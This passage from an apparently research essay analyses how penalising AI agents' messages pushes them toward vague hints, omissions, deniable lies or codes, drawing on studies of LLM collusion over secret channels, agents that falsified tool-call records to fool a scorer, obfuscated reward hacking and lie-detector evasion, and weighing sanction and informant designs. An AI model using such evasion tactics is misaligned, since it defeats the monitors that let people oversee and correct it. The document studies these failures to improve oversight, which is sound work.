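None of these experiments trained a model, and a model trained with rewards that depended on the monitor might behave quite differently. Newer models have also replaced all three commercial ones, and Kaushik and colleagues describe the comparisons between model families as snapshots. The difference between Claude's lenient monitor and Gemini's strict one could easily change with the next release, and the profit from hinting would change with it.

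### Talk on channels without a monitor

If agents soften their language because of a monitor, they should speak plainly where nobody punishes their wording. Three studies of private or unsanctioned channels are relevant to this prediction, and two of them include more recent models.

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents a private channel, or secret strategic advice, to share with one other player. The agents were playing either a bluffing card game or a game about harvesting apples beside a river that somebody has to keep clean. Zeng and Rudzicz told the agents that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players, and let them refuse it. Ten of the twelve models in the main test accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, often acknowledging the unfairness, so most of these models didn't need a euphemism before they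 would join a scheme. When four small open models played with the tools, allied agents coordinated against the rest and created lasting score gaps.

The other two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, refused every offer that called the tool unfair. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, Claude accepted the channel every time and the advice 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the advice 90% of the time. Four additional frontier models followed the same pattern, and the newer models in the study included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. This is good evidence for the earlier suspicion that safety training may make models refuse wrongdoing more reliably when it is described plainly than when it is described in softer words. A speaker who wants such a model to collude has reason to be vague even when nobody else is reading, because the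 model would be more likely to refuse a blunt offer. In the formula, uptake would then rise as directness falls.

In the same study, Zeng and Rudzicz also tested models without the instruction to maximize survival and points. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret advice fell from 100% to 14%, although it still accepted the channel every time. DeepSeek-R1 became less willing to accept either. The behavior of the eight open-weight models in the main test didn't change. The speaker's instructions in the collusion game may therefore make some models seem more willing to scheme than they are, and make little difference to others.

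In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents cooperative jobs, such as dividing up software tasks or arranging hospital transfers, and opened a secret channel between some of them. To measure collusion, they had a language model judge what the agents wrote and calculated how the agents' actions compared with those that would have been best for the whole group. Agents often planned in writing to collude but then chose actions that weren't collusive. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper" and suggest that the agents may have coordinated badly or had no workable way to carry out the plan.

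Most models showed some tendency to collude once they had the private channel, even with no instruction to do so. But a private channel doesn't guarantee blunt language, because an agent that has never framed its conduct as a scheme has no blunter wording to hold back. In the paper's sample exchanges, an agent with no hidden goal sounds as if it is sharing out work with a friend, while an agent whose instructions gave it a hidden goal talks openly about leaving the heavy jobs to others.

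The gap between talk and results affects how to interpret the collusion game, because the monitor sees only the message and deducts points whether or not the speaker carries out the plan. Judging agents by their messages alone makes those whose plans came to nothing look guilty and misses those that quietly favored one another.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are the least artificial case. OpenAI had given them hacking exercises, some of them accidentally impossible, and had meant to keep the agents apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written after an outside team spent six days at the company, says they left one another messages as folder names in a shared software store. The messages METR quotes discuss cheating openly. One agent asks whether a new technique could fake the output that would count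 as success. Another presses a fellow agent to honor its commitment to a risky experiment, arguing that it had already lost its chance of a score and that hundreds of others would benefit. The messages are hard to read because they are full of capitals, underscores and abbreviations, but the agents probably wrote them this way more to fit them into folder names than to make them deniable.

The agents tried to hide how they had obtained their answers by falsifying the record of their actions, which they wrongly believed an automated scorer would check. METR found faked tool calls, mostly small tests, in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. In the cases it saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the scorer, not people. They showed no sign of trying to disguise their written reasoning, which often described the plan.

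The theory predicts plain language here, because nobody on the board punished wording and blunt requests brought help from agents with the same problem. More than 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted as already active there joined the attack once it began. The incident can't show whether the same agents would have hinted if a monitor had been reading the board. It also doesn't rule out hints among the 70,000 messages. Veiled messages are much harder to find than plain ones, and METR had to delegate much of the searching to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

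## How training against a monitor changes what is said

In the 50-round collusion game, speakers were told to look for wording that the monitor would punish lightly, and they could see the results of earlier rounds. Training can make a model vaguer without such instructions, and without the model intending to hide anything.

Suppose that, in one attempt during reinforcement learning, a model words a proposal softly, its partner joins in, and the monitor deducts only a few points. The algorithm will reinforce that wording whether the model used it to get past the monitor, to be polite, or by chance.

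Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for bad behavior, and at first rewarded it for how concerning its findings looked. The model learned to manufacture alarming findings. A monitor's penalty shapes language by the same process, except that it rewards language that looks less concerning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and vague wording can be treated as one such trait.

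Training might also make a model try to please its grader. Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test in which researchers teach a model what its grader and another authority each prefer, then track which one it tries to please. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the test to Olmo 3, an open model, and did not reproduce the effect. A model could drift towards hints even without trying to please its grader, because the training algorithm changes its wording either way.

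### How much a reward changes the wording

If training did nothing but maximize reward, the ideal result would be a model that always produced its highest-earning output, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Such a model loses fluency and variety. Developers therefore often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and train for the highest value of:

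average reward − β × drift

Drift is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. (The technical name is Kullback–Leibler divergence.) The number β sets how much reward the model must gain to justify a given amount of drift. The best possible model under this rule has:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z

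Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best model, write the training objective as a single average:

average of β × log[old probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ new probability]

Multiplying the old probability by exp(reward/β) gives Z times the probability in the formula. The objective therefore equals β × log Z minus β times the trained model's drift from the formula. Training can't change β × log Z. Drift is never negative, and it is zero only when the trained model matches the formula exactly.

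*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same result for rewards based on human preferences and for rewards that a program can check. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof for whole sequences of actions, so the formula also covers an agent that sends a message and then acts on it.

The earlier example from the collusion game gave a speaker 40 points for passing, 45 for an outright proposal and 60 for a vague one. Suppose that before training the model passes 90% of the time, proposes outright 9% of the time and proposes vaguely 1% of the time. The formula gives these shares after training:

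| What the speaker does | Before training | β = 10 | β = 5 | β = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes (40 points) | 90% | 80% | 53% | 3% |
| Proposes outright (45 points) | 9% | 13% | 14% | 2% |
| Proposes vaguely (60 points) | 1% | 7% | 32% | 95% |

The effect is so strong because the odds of each proposal depend exponentially on its reward. At β = 2.5, the vague proposal's 15-point advantage multiplies its odds relative to the outright one by exp(6), or about 400. This makes the vague proposal 45 times more common than the outright one, although it was nine times rarer before training.

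In the last column, proposals of both kinds together rise from 10% to 97%, while outright proposals fall from 9% to 2%. A developer who counted only outright proposals might conclude that the penalty had worked.

Without the monitor's deductions, the outright proposal would earn 80 points and the vague one 75, and training at β = 2.5 would make the speaker propose outright more than 98% of the time. The speaker learns to collude with or without the deductions because the reward includes the money from the scheme. The monitor determines which wording it learns. If the reward consisted only of the monitor's deductions, the same training would make the speaker pass almost every time.

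The values of β in this example suit a game scored in tens of points. Many training tasks give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and need a much smaller β. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses 0.001 as the default, and found that raising it to 0.1 lowered the model's capability by more than five percentage points. At 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 would in theory multiply a wording's odds by about 22,000. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some recent work drops the drift penalty. The penalties in current use may therefore do little to hold back a wording that gets more reward.

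Real training stops short of the ideal, however, and learns only from the attempts it samples. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) used 100 training steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts in each step, for a total of 51,200 attempts. In a run of that size, a wording that starts out in 1% of attempts would appear about 500 times even if it never became more common. A wording that starts out in one in a million attempts probably wouldn't appear at all, so the algorithm couldn't reinforce it.

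The 1% in the example is invented. Real models may start with quite different rates of hinting, since Claude sometimes hinted in the single messages it sent in the collusion game and Gemini did not.

### Four possible results of a penalty

Penalizing agents for what they write can stop the forbidden conduct, or it can leave the conduct in place and teach agents to avoid mentioning it, to hint at it or to describe it in code.

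Training against a monitor should stop an agent's misbehavior if no form of it gets more reward than behaving well. This may be because the monitor catches every form, or because the misbehavior was never rewarded in the first place. Developers hope for this result, and it may be the usual one for much ordinary misbehavior.

If an act is still rewarded and nobody else needs to know about it, the agent can leave it out of what it writes. This applies especially to written reasoning, where only the model needs to read the plan. If the model can take a shortcut without first writing about it, the model loses nothing by omitting the sentence that reveals the shortcut. Omission becomes harder when the plan is so complicated that the model has to work it out in writing.

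An agent that needs a partner can't leave the proposal out as easily. In the collusion game, far fewer partners took the money after no message than after a vague remark. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that model sellers colluded significantly more when they could talk to one another. Training against a monitor should therefore favor hints when an agent needs a partner. The speaker can draw on the many euphemisms and polite evasions in the human writing it learned from, and a partner that learned from similar writing can understand them without further training.

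A code lacks this advantage because a coded message recruits nobody until the partner knows the key, so until then it earns no more reward than noise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how agents trained from scratch on reward alone can develop shared symbol systems, but those agents start without a language. Research that *SAGE* (2026) reviews suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks mostly strengthens patterns a language model already has. Under the formula, if a hint and a code earned the same reward, training would leave the ratio between them unchanged, so a hint that started out 10,000 times as common as a code would stay that way.

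Agents are more likely to develop codes if hinting no longer benefits them, for example because the monitor penalizes hints as heavily as outright proposals. Codes could also develop gradually when the speaker and its partner train together. A phrase that began as a hint anyone could follow might change a little at each step, until only the two agents understood it.

### Lies that nobody can prove

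An experiment with people shows how penalizing detectable dishonesty can leave undetectable dishonesty in place. Tergiman and Villeval (2019), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, had 579 people play an investment game. A project manager received three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star, and reported a number of stars to an investor. The investor decided whether to invest, and then both saw one of the cards, drawn at random. The investment succeeded if that card showed a star.

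A manager who announced three stars but had none was certain to be exposed, because any card drawn would be blank. The chance of exposure was two in three for a manager who had one star and one in three for one who had two. A manager who falsely announced two stars could never be caught, because drawing either a star or a blank is consistent with that claim, so Tergiman and Villeval call this lie deniable.

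Over 92% of the managers lied at least once. When they met a new investor each round, up to 97% of those who lied told lies that the card could expose. When they stayed with the same investor, who could refuse to invest after catching them, the two riskiest kinds of lie disappeared and the one-in-three kind became less common. The threat had no discernible effect on deniable lies.

Tergiman and Villeval describe this as replacing detectable lies with deniable ones. The stronger finding is that the threat removed detectable lies but did not affect deniable ones. A monitor that counted proven lies would have recorded a large improvement, although investors still earned far less than they would have with full information.

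These lies differ from hints because the speaker hopes the investor will believe the plain statement, "two stars", whereas a hint works only if the partner recognizes the meaning behind it. Managers chose their lies strategically, knowing the risks, so the experiment doesn't show what blind reinforcement would do. It does support the assumption that speakers respond to what a monitor can prove. Tergiman and Villeval also cite earlier experiments in which punishing lies didn't make people more truthful when they could pretend not to know the answer.

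### Honesty or evasion

The experiment with models that comes closest to this one used an automatic lie detector. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a set of about 65,000 examples in which a user asks an AI assistant about inconvenient information it has. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each example has a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts the facts the assistant was given.

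Cundy and Gleave used a detector that estimated from a model's internal activations whether an answer was a lie. They set the reward at 2 for a lie the detector missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie it caught. These rewards represent cheap human raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless something alerts them to it. Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama models with eight billion parameters or fewer on preferences generated from these rewards.

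One comparison covered two training methods, GRPO and DPO. GRPO lets the model explore by generating its own answers and learning from their scores. DPO trains the model on a fixed set of answer pairs.

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the model abruptly shifted to lying in answer to the vast majority of questions once the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. DPO models became deceptive more gradually, and their deception rate stayed below 25% with realistic detectors.

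Against a detector that catches 57% of lies, a lie chosen at random has an expected reward of 2 × 0.43 − 0.57, or about 0.3, compared with 1 for telling the truth. Random lying has a higher expected reward than telling the truth only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. The GRPO model lied anyway because it had learned to produce lies that the detector missed. Cundy and Gleave ran the detector on the original model's activations, so the trained model could evade it only by changing its text.

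The strength of the drift penalty also mattered. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty produced models that told undetected lies about 90% of the time, and a stronger one brought lying down towards zero. When the detector caught about 90%, the penalty made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave think undetected lies were then too rare for the scoring model to learn to score them highly.

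With the weakest penalty tested, nearly every answer followed the same template, full of caution and attributions to early reports. This is some evidence against the view that training only selects from ordinary language, since people don't answer every question with one formula. The template is still closer to hedging than to a code, because anybody could understand it.

Many of the evasive answers got much higher suspicion scores from the detector than truthful ones did, but still fell below the cutoff for flagging. A lower cutoff would have caught more of the lies but also raised more false alarms.

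Cundy and Gleave found that training against a monitor can produce either honesty or evasion. Their evasive models told the user outright lies that were meant to be believed, rather than hinting. They also note that training for reasoning models uses increasingly weak drift penalties, so a strong penalty may be impractical for the largest models.

### Penalizing a model's written reasoning

Omission is easiest to observe when a monitor penalizes reasoning. In *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied this using reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. According to Cundy and Gleave, a monitor read the model's chain of thought during training, and a plan to hack the test lowered the reward. The model's reasoning changed so that it no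 longer triggered the monitor, which researchers call obfuscated reward hacking.

Google later got a similar result when it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

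In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at roughly the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence about why the model took more shortcuts, since a model can learn to take more of them whenever they increase its reward.

Omission may not have been the only change. If shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the signs of them, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to about 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to about 80, a drop of 10%. Hacking-related terms fell by 61%, so the model may have kept mentioning many of its shortcuts, but in fewer or milder words. This inference is rough because the two measurements differ, but it is worth checking because the theory of hints predicts milder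 wording but not omission.

Instructions can have a similar effect without training. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) added a regulator's warning to the prompts of agents that set prices. The number of sentences explicitly mentioning price wars in the agents' reasoning fell from 1,610 to 503. Agents whose prompt had made them favor stable prices still reasoned in favor of stability.

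A result from the UK AI Security Institute complicates Cundy and Gleave's advice to use a strong drift penalty. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained models that learned to hack coding tests. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, they found that drift penalties caused unfaithful reasoning, meaning reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer. One possible explanation is that the starting model rarely writes about cheating, so a sentence that announces a cheat adds to the drift and is penalized. Training would then favor cheating with ordinary-looking reasoning. A drift penalty that protects honesty in one setting could therefore discourage models from disclosing cheating in another, even when no monitor reads the reasoning.

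### Reasons to doubt a shift towards hints

None of these trained models had to recruit a partner. The models that hid their shortcuts could leave them unmentioned, and the deceptive assistants only had to make a user believe them. The experiments show that training pressure changes wording, and can do so without stopping the conduct. The claim that it would lead to hints when a partner must understand the message is still an inference from the theory and from the untrained models in the collusion game.

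The inference could fail if softer wording reduces cooperation too much, as it did for GPT-5.1 over 50 rounds. Training such a model might teach it to drop the scheme. The same would happen if training didn't reward collusion, and few developers set out to reward it. The danger comes mainly from tasks where agents can raise their scores together in ways the developer failed to rule out.

Training can also improve behavior beyond what it directly penalizes. OpenAI found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) in realistic scenarios improved models on several other tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results with others. If honesty spreads like this, an agent that learns not to make forbidden proposals may also stop hinting at them, but the weaker results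 make this hard to rely on.

If trained agents become vaguer, the monitor may not be the cause. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied models before and after training to satisfy users, without a monitor. On one benchmark, vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim rose by 26.8%, and true but misleading statements rose by 57.8%. Plain falsehoods also increased. In a shopping test, Llama-3-8b claimed that a product had a feature the user wanted in 67.9% of the cases where it had information to the contrary, up from 11.8% before training. Training a model to please users can evidently make its language vaguer, so isolating the monitor's effect requires comparing the monitored model with one that had the same training without the monitor.

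The most direct test would train a speaker and a partner together while a monitor reads their messages and lowers the speaker's reward for suspicious ones. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) includes several parts of this test. It used reinforcement learning to train trading agents and, in one condition, let two of them exchange messages of up to 30 words. A judge model found a proposal to coordinate in 71% of the messages, though some of these proposals were only to stay neutral when there was little to gain from trading. The messages had no effect on profits, so the agents had no reason to soften them, and the wording was often blunt: "Let's sell in sync to minimize price impact."

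Penalizing messages like that one would show whether the agents stopped coordinating or changed how they did it. If they kept coordinating their trades, an experimenter could withhold the messages. If the coordination continued, the agents no longer needed to communicate. If it collapsed, the experimenter could give the messages to an untrained copy of the partner. If the copy understood them and joined in, that would suggest the agents were using hints, because hints rely on ordinary language. If it could not make sense of them, that would suggest the two agents had learned a code together.

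## Sanction rules and the reward for vague wording

If training favors whichever wording earns the speaker most, a developer can change that wording by changing what the monitor punishes and how heavily. The speaker's average payoff in the collusion game is U = 30 + 50c − s. In the running example, an outright proposal that always works earns 45 points after a 35-point deduction, a hint that works 90% of the time earns 60 after a 15-point deduction, and passing earns 40.

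A developer may want speakers who propose collusion to do so plainly. To remove the reward for vagueness, the developer must limit the reduction in sanction for softer wording to 50 points times the drop in uptake. For example, if a hint lowers uptake from 1 to 0.9, its sanction can be at most 5 points lighter than the sanction for an outright proposal.

Removing the reward for collusion is a separate aim. The speaker must then do at least as well by passing, which requires

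s ≥ 50c − 10

for every message he could send. The sanction has to be at least 40 points for a message that always works, 35 for one that works 90% of the time and 15 for one that works half the time. A rule can achieve either aim without the other, as the payoffs below show.

| Sanction | Outright proposal earns | Hint earns | Best choice (passing earns 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 for an outright proposal, 15 for a hint | 45 | 60 | Hint |
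| 20 for either | 60 | 55 | Propose outright |
| 35 for an outright proposal, 30 for a hint | 45 | 45 | Either proposal |
| 35 times the monitor's confidence (100% and 80%) | 45 | 47 | Hint |
| 45 for an outright proposal, 15 for a hint | 35 | 60 | Hint |
| 45 for an outright proposal, 36 for a hint | 35 | 39 | Pass |
| 40 for taking, whatever the wording | 40 | 35 | Pass or propose outright |

When hinting and passing earn the same reward in training, the drift penalty keeps the ratio of hints to passes where it was, so hinting must earn less than passing to become relatively rarer. With β at 2.5, as in the strongest training example, it must earn about 6 points less to become ten times rarer relative to passing.

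### Punishing the act

Suppose the monitor ignores the message and deducts a fixed number of points from any speaker who tries to take the money. Softer wording then makes the proposal less likely to succeed without reducing the deduction, so plain speech is best again. The deduction must be at least 40 points to deter collusion, because a plain proposal that always works earns 80 before the sanction. With a smaller deduction, speakers collude openly.

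Unlike a penalty for the message, a penalty for the act also gives the speaker a reason to back out, because he can still avoid it by not acting.

To apply the deduction, the monitor has to find out about the act. If it notices only half of all attempts, the deduction must double to 80, which is everything a successful speaker has. A monitor that notices fewer than half therefore can't deter him with any deduction. The monitor in the collusion game never sees the act, and a monitor that relied on the Hugging Face agents' falsified records would have missed some of what they did.

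The chance of being caught must also be the same for every wording. Suppose the monitor confiscates all the points of any speaker it catches taking, but uses the messages to decide whom to investigate. If it investigates 60% of speakers who proposed outright and 30% of those who hinted, the outright proposal earns 32 points on average and the hint earns 52.5, so hinting is rewarded even though the monitor officially punishes only acts. If it investigates half of all speakers at random, the outright proposal earns 40 and the hint 37.5.

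Blocking a scheme also gives the speaker a reason to hint. If the monitor stops the speaker or the partner whenever it reads a plain proposal, plain wording lowers the chance of success. Agents will keep writing plainly only as long as plain messages don't get their plans investigated or stopped more often than vague ones. A developer who wants to stay informed has to leave some of what the messages reveal unused, or use it in ways that don't affect the agents' rewards.

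Deducting reward after the fact does not restore a deleted backup or recall a leaked password. This is less of a problem in training, where a developer can run the task in a sealed copy of the environment and inspect the result before assigning the reward. When an agent works on real systems, a monitor may have to act on the agent's words before it can see the result.

The developer can also punish the partner's act. If the monitor in the collusion game deducted 20 points from a partner who took, the partner would need to be 60% sure of the speaker instead of 20%. With a monitor that punishes at 91% confidence, this would shrink the deniable range from 20–91% to 60–91% without penalizing any more messages. It would mostly affect hints, since an outright proposal usually leaves the partner more than 60% sure. This change seems to have among the fewest drawbacks of those considered here, provided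 that the monitor can see what the partner does.

### Punishing the words

A monitor that punishes messages can respond before any harm occurs, but it needs to punish hints almost as heavily as outright proposals. In the experiments by Kaushik and colleagues, the original vague remark recruited partners so often that monitors would have had to deduct 35 points with Gemini partners, 39 with Claude and 40 with GPT-5.1 to make the remark no better than passing. The 35-point cap is just enough for Gemini and too low for the other two.

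A monitor that judges wording cannot punish a speaker who says nothing, however heavy the penalty. In the version of the game without messages, so many partners took even without a message that a speaker who took silently would have averaged 50 to 58 points, more than by passing.

Many automated monitors produce a suspicion score, and a developer might scale the sanction to it. Suppose the monitor deducts 35 points times its confidence that the message proposed collusion, and that this confidence is 100% for an outright proposal and 80% for a hint. The speaker then loses 28 points for the hint instead of 35, plus 5 points from lost uptake, so hinting still leaves the speaker 2 points better off. If the monitor punished only above 91% confidence, the hint would receive no penalty and leave the speaker 30 points better off than the outright proposal.

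Under this rule, softer wording gives the agent an advantage whenever the drop in the monitor's confidence is more than about 1.4 times (50/35) the drop in the partner's uptake. The hint in the example would lose its advantage only if the monitor were at least 86% sure about it.

Raising the maximum deduction increases the reward for being vaguer but also lowers the payoff from all collusion. With a maximum of 44 points, the outright proposal earns 36 and the hint 39.8, both less than passing would, so the speaker should pass. But a subtler hint might leave the monitor only 40% sure and still persuade the partner 80% of the time. Deterring that hint would require a maximum of 75 points. The developer has to set the maximum high enough to deter the message with the largest gap between what the partner and the monitor understand, and may not know which message that is.

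A heavier penalty for outright proposals alone is the rule most likely to mislead a developer. Raising that penalty from 35 to 45 points makes an outright proposal worse than passing but leaves the hint at 60. In the earlier training example with β at 2.5, the share of outright proposals would fall from 2% to about 0.04%, which might look like success, but the share of hints would rise from 95% to 97%.

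Heavy penalties for hints do serious harm to innocent speakers. If the partner knows no more than the monitor, he acts on a remark only when at least one in five such remarks is a real proposal. A monitor that deducted 35 points for every such remark could therefore penalize up to four innocent speakers for each guilty one, and each innocent speaker who passed would finish with 5 points instead of 40. The ratio could be much worse if the partner had extra information, perhaps from earlier dealings with the speaker, that let him recognize a proposal in a phrase most agents use innocently.

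A developer can instead remove the reward for vagueness by punishing plain proposals less. If the deduction for an outright proposal fell from 35 to 20 and the deduction for a hint stayed at 15, either would earn the speaker 60 points. Innocent speakers would lose no more than before, and speakers would no longer gain by disguising their plans. This is a bad rule for training because it increases the reward for collusion. It makes more sense in a test meant to find out what agents would propose.

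### Strict laws against attempted bribery

*Go Figure* (Mialon and Mialon, 2013) models speech that may convey something other than its literal meaning, and applies the model to terseness, irony and veiled bribes. The model predicts that figurative speech is more likely when the listener benefits more from understanding it correctly.

The collusion game gives a similar result. If joining a successful scheme gained the partner 90 points over passing, rather than 40, his threshold would fall from 20% to 10%, and vaguer remarks would be enough to recruit him. A larger reward for the speaker favors plainer speech, so raising both rewards could make the speaker either vaguer or plainer.

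Mialon and Mialon also use their model to make a new argument that laws which strictly punish attempted bribery are effective. In the collusion game, such a law could narrow the gap between the sanctions for hinting and for asking outright, provided courts also apply it to veiled offers. If courts apply it only to explicit offers, it could instead push people to hint, which would still prevent some bribes if listeners miss or ignore some of the hints.

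The narrower version of the law reduces collusion less when hints work well. With the 45-point penalty for explicit proposals, the speaker in the example switches to a hint that succeeds 90% of the time, so collusion falls by only a tenth. If his best hint worked 60% of the time, it would earn him 45 points, still more than passing, and collusion would fall by two-fifths. People who bribe strangers may well have a similar success rate. The models that played the collusion game under a monitor almost always acted on the vague remark, so this version would do little to reduce their collusion.

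Sanctions too light to stop an offense may still change it. *A study on bribery networks with a focus on harassment bribery* (2022) summarizes work by Basu, Basu and Cordella in which bribes grow larger as expected penalties rise and disappear only when the penalties are high enough.

### Partners who might report

A developer could also reward agents for reporting a proposal instead of joining in. This would lower uptake, because a partner that reports a proposal does not act on it. It would also leave the proposing agent unsure whether its partner will report it, and similar uncertainty about the listener made a hint attractive to the driver in the bribery model.

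Suppose some partners report every proposal they receive, including hints, while the rest behave as before. The monitor already deducts 35 points for an outright proposal, so reporting one adds no penalty. Reporting a hint raises the deduction from 15 to 35 only if the report gives the monitor enough proof.

| Share of partners who report | Outright proposal | Hint, report adds no proof | Hint, report adds proof |
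|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| 10% | 40 | 55.5 | 53.5 |
| 20% | 35 | 51 | 47 |
| 40% | 25 | 42 | 34 |

Outright proposals stop benefiting the speaker once 10% of partners report them. Hints still benefit the speaker until about 31% of partners report them if the reports supply proof, or about 44% if they don't. A program that turns 20% of agents into informants would therefore make speakers vaguer without stopping them. To discourage hints, an informant has to tell the monitor something the message doesn't already show, for example by asking the speaker what the hint means and passing on the answer.

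Informants also need a reason to come forward. One proposal for reducing bribery, asymmetric punishment, spares one party so that they can safely report the other. According to *A study on bribery networks with a focus on harassment bribery*, Basu and colleagues found that this eliminates bribery only when reporting places little burden on the person who reports.

### Cartels that promise not to report

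Antitrust authorities have long relied on informants. Under a leniency program, a company that reports its own cartel escapes some or all of the fine, which should make members distrust one another. Leniency worked well in several earlier experiments, where players could communicate only through price signals. In one, players reported 97% of cartels.

In *Leniency Programs and the Design of Antitrust* (Dijkstra, Haan and Schoonbeek, 2021), 140 students played a pricing game in fixed pairs for at least 20 rounds. Each player set a price from 1 to 10, and the cheaper seller got the whole market. Players could first chat freely if both agreed to, but any chat counted as a cartel, whatever they wrote, until the authority detected it. In the versions with an authority, the chance of detection without a report was 15% per round, and the fine was 9 points. Under leniency, a player who alone reported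 the cartel paid a small reporting charge, plus a fine of 1 point only if an investigation had already begun.

| | No authority | Authority | Authority with leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets with a cartel, average over 20 rounds | 85.8% | 38.5% | 25.0% |
| Average round in which the first cartel formed | 3.8 | 4.4 | 8.7 |
| Average price, rounds 1 to 5 | 6.72 | 7.80 | 5.66 |
| Average price, rounds 16 to 20 | 8.42 | 8.32 | 8.21 |

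The authority's presence clearly reduced the number of cartels. Adding leniency delayed cartels but did not reduce their number by a statistically significant amount, and by the last five rounds prices were similar in all versions. The chats help explain this. Of the groups that talked under leniency, 73% agreed not to report if an investigation began. Some players also used the program to support the cartel by threatening to report a partner who broke the price agreement.

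The fine did not depend on what players wrote, so they had nothing to gain from vague wording, and every group that chatted discussed prices. The formula predicts this when the sanction is the same at every level of directness, but Dijkstra and colleagues did not run a comparison version with lighter fines for vaguer chats.

Their results also show that punishing words has limited effect once the partner has understood them. Under leniency, prices averaged 9.50 during cartels and 9.02 after a cartel had ended, which was not a significant difference. Players kept honoring the old agreement without a new chat, as some had arranged in advance, so an authority that looked only for further messages would have missed the continued collusion.

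Fining all talk is rarely practical because agents that work together have to communicate, so a monitor must distinguish forbidden messages from ordinary ones. In *The Leniency Rule Revisited*, Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2021) gave this task to a participant. Three players acted as firms and chatted for 60 seconds before every round except the first, and a fourth acted as the competition authority. When a firm reported, or in a random 10% of rounds, the authority read the chats and prices and could take none, half or all of each firm's profits from the cartel. Players in this role earned more if their decisions matched those of an expert in competition law, and they were instructed to treat a roundabout description of a price like the price itself.

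Leniency did not make firms more careful about what they wrote, although Andres and colleagues had expected it to. Messages that explicitly tried to coordinate prices made up 6.7% of the total with leniency and 6.0% without. The expert found about the same amount of cartel activity in both versions, and average prices were 6.59 with leniency and 6.70 without. Firms reported 10 of 44 cartels with leniency and 4 of 32 without, which is not a significant difference.

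This seems to count against the idea that doubt about a partner encourages hints, but the test is weak. Reporting was rare even with leniency, so the program probably gave firms little reason to doubt one another. With 50 groups, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. The firms also did not know exactly where the authority would draw the line between legal and illegal talk.

Two other results suggest limits to punishing firms for what they say. The players acting as authorities agreed with the expert in only 76% of cases on the simple question of whether a firm had taken part in a cartel, even though they had training, detailed guidance and a financial incentive to be accurate. And in rounds where the expert found no cartel, and the authority therefore had no forbidden message to punish, prices still averaged 5.71, well above the competitive price of 3. Harmless conversation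 may have built enough trust to keep prices up, or the firms may have done so by watching one another's prices.

Andres et al. and Dijkstra et al. both suspect that free conversation weakens leniency programs by building trust. If the same applies to AI agents, a reward for reporting would work best among agents that have had little chance to talk, or that can exchange only fixed types of message. Such limits would also make the agents less useful to each other in legitimate work. The experiments involved only people. The pairs and groups stayed together throughout, so the results are a better guide to agents that work together for a long time than to agents that meet once.

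### Informants need deniability too

Honest agents may also have good reasons to want deniable messages. An informant who warns a monitor about a partner's scheme may suffer if the partner finds out. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) show in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* that an authority can discourage informants from reporting if its actions track their reports too closely.

In their model, one informant knows whether a potential offender has misbehaved and sends the authority either an accusation or a clean report. The offender doesn't see the report, but he sees whether the authority investigates him. If the authority investigates only after accusations, he can infer from an investigation that the informant accused him. He can therefore threaten the informant with severe retaliation if anyone investigates him. The informant then sends a clean report, the authority doesn't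 investigate, and the offender never has to carry out the threat.

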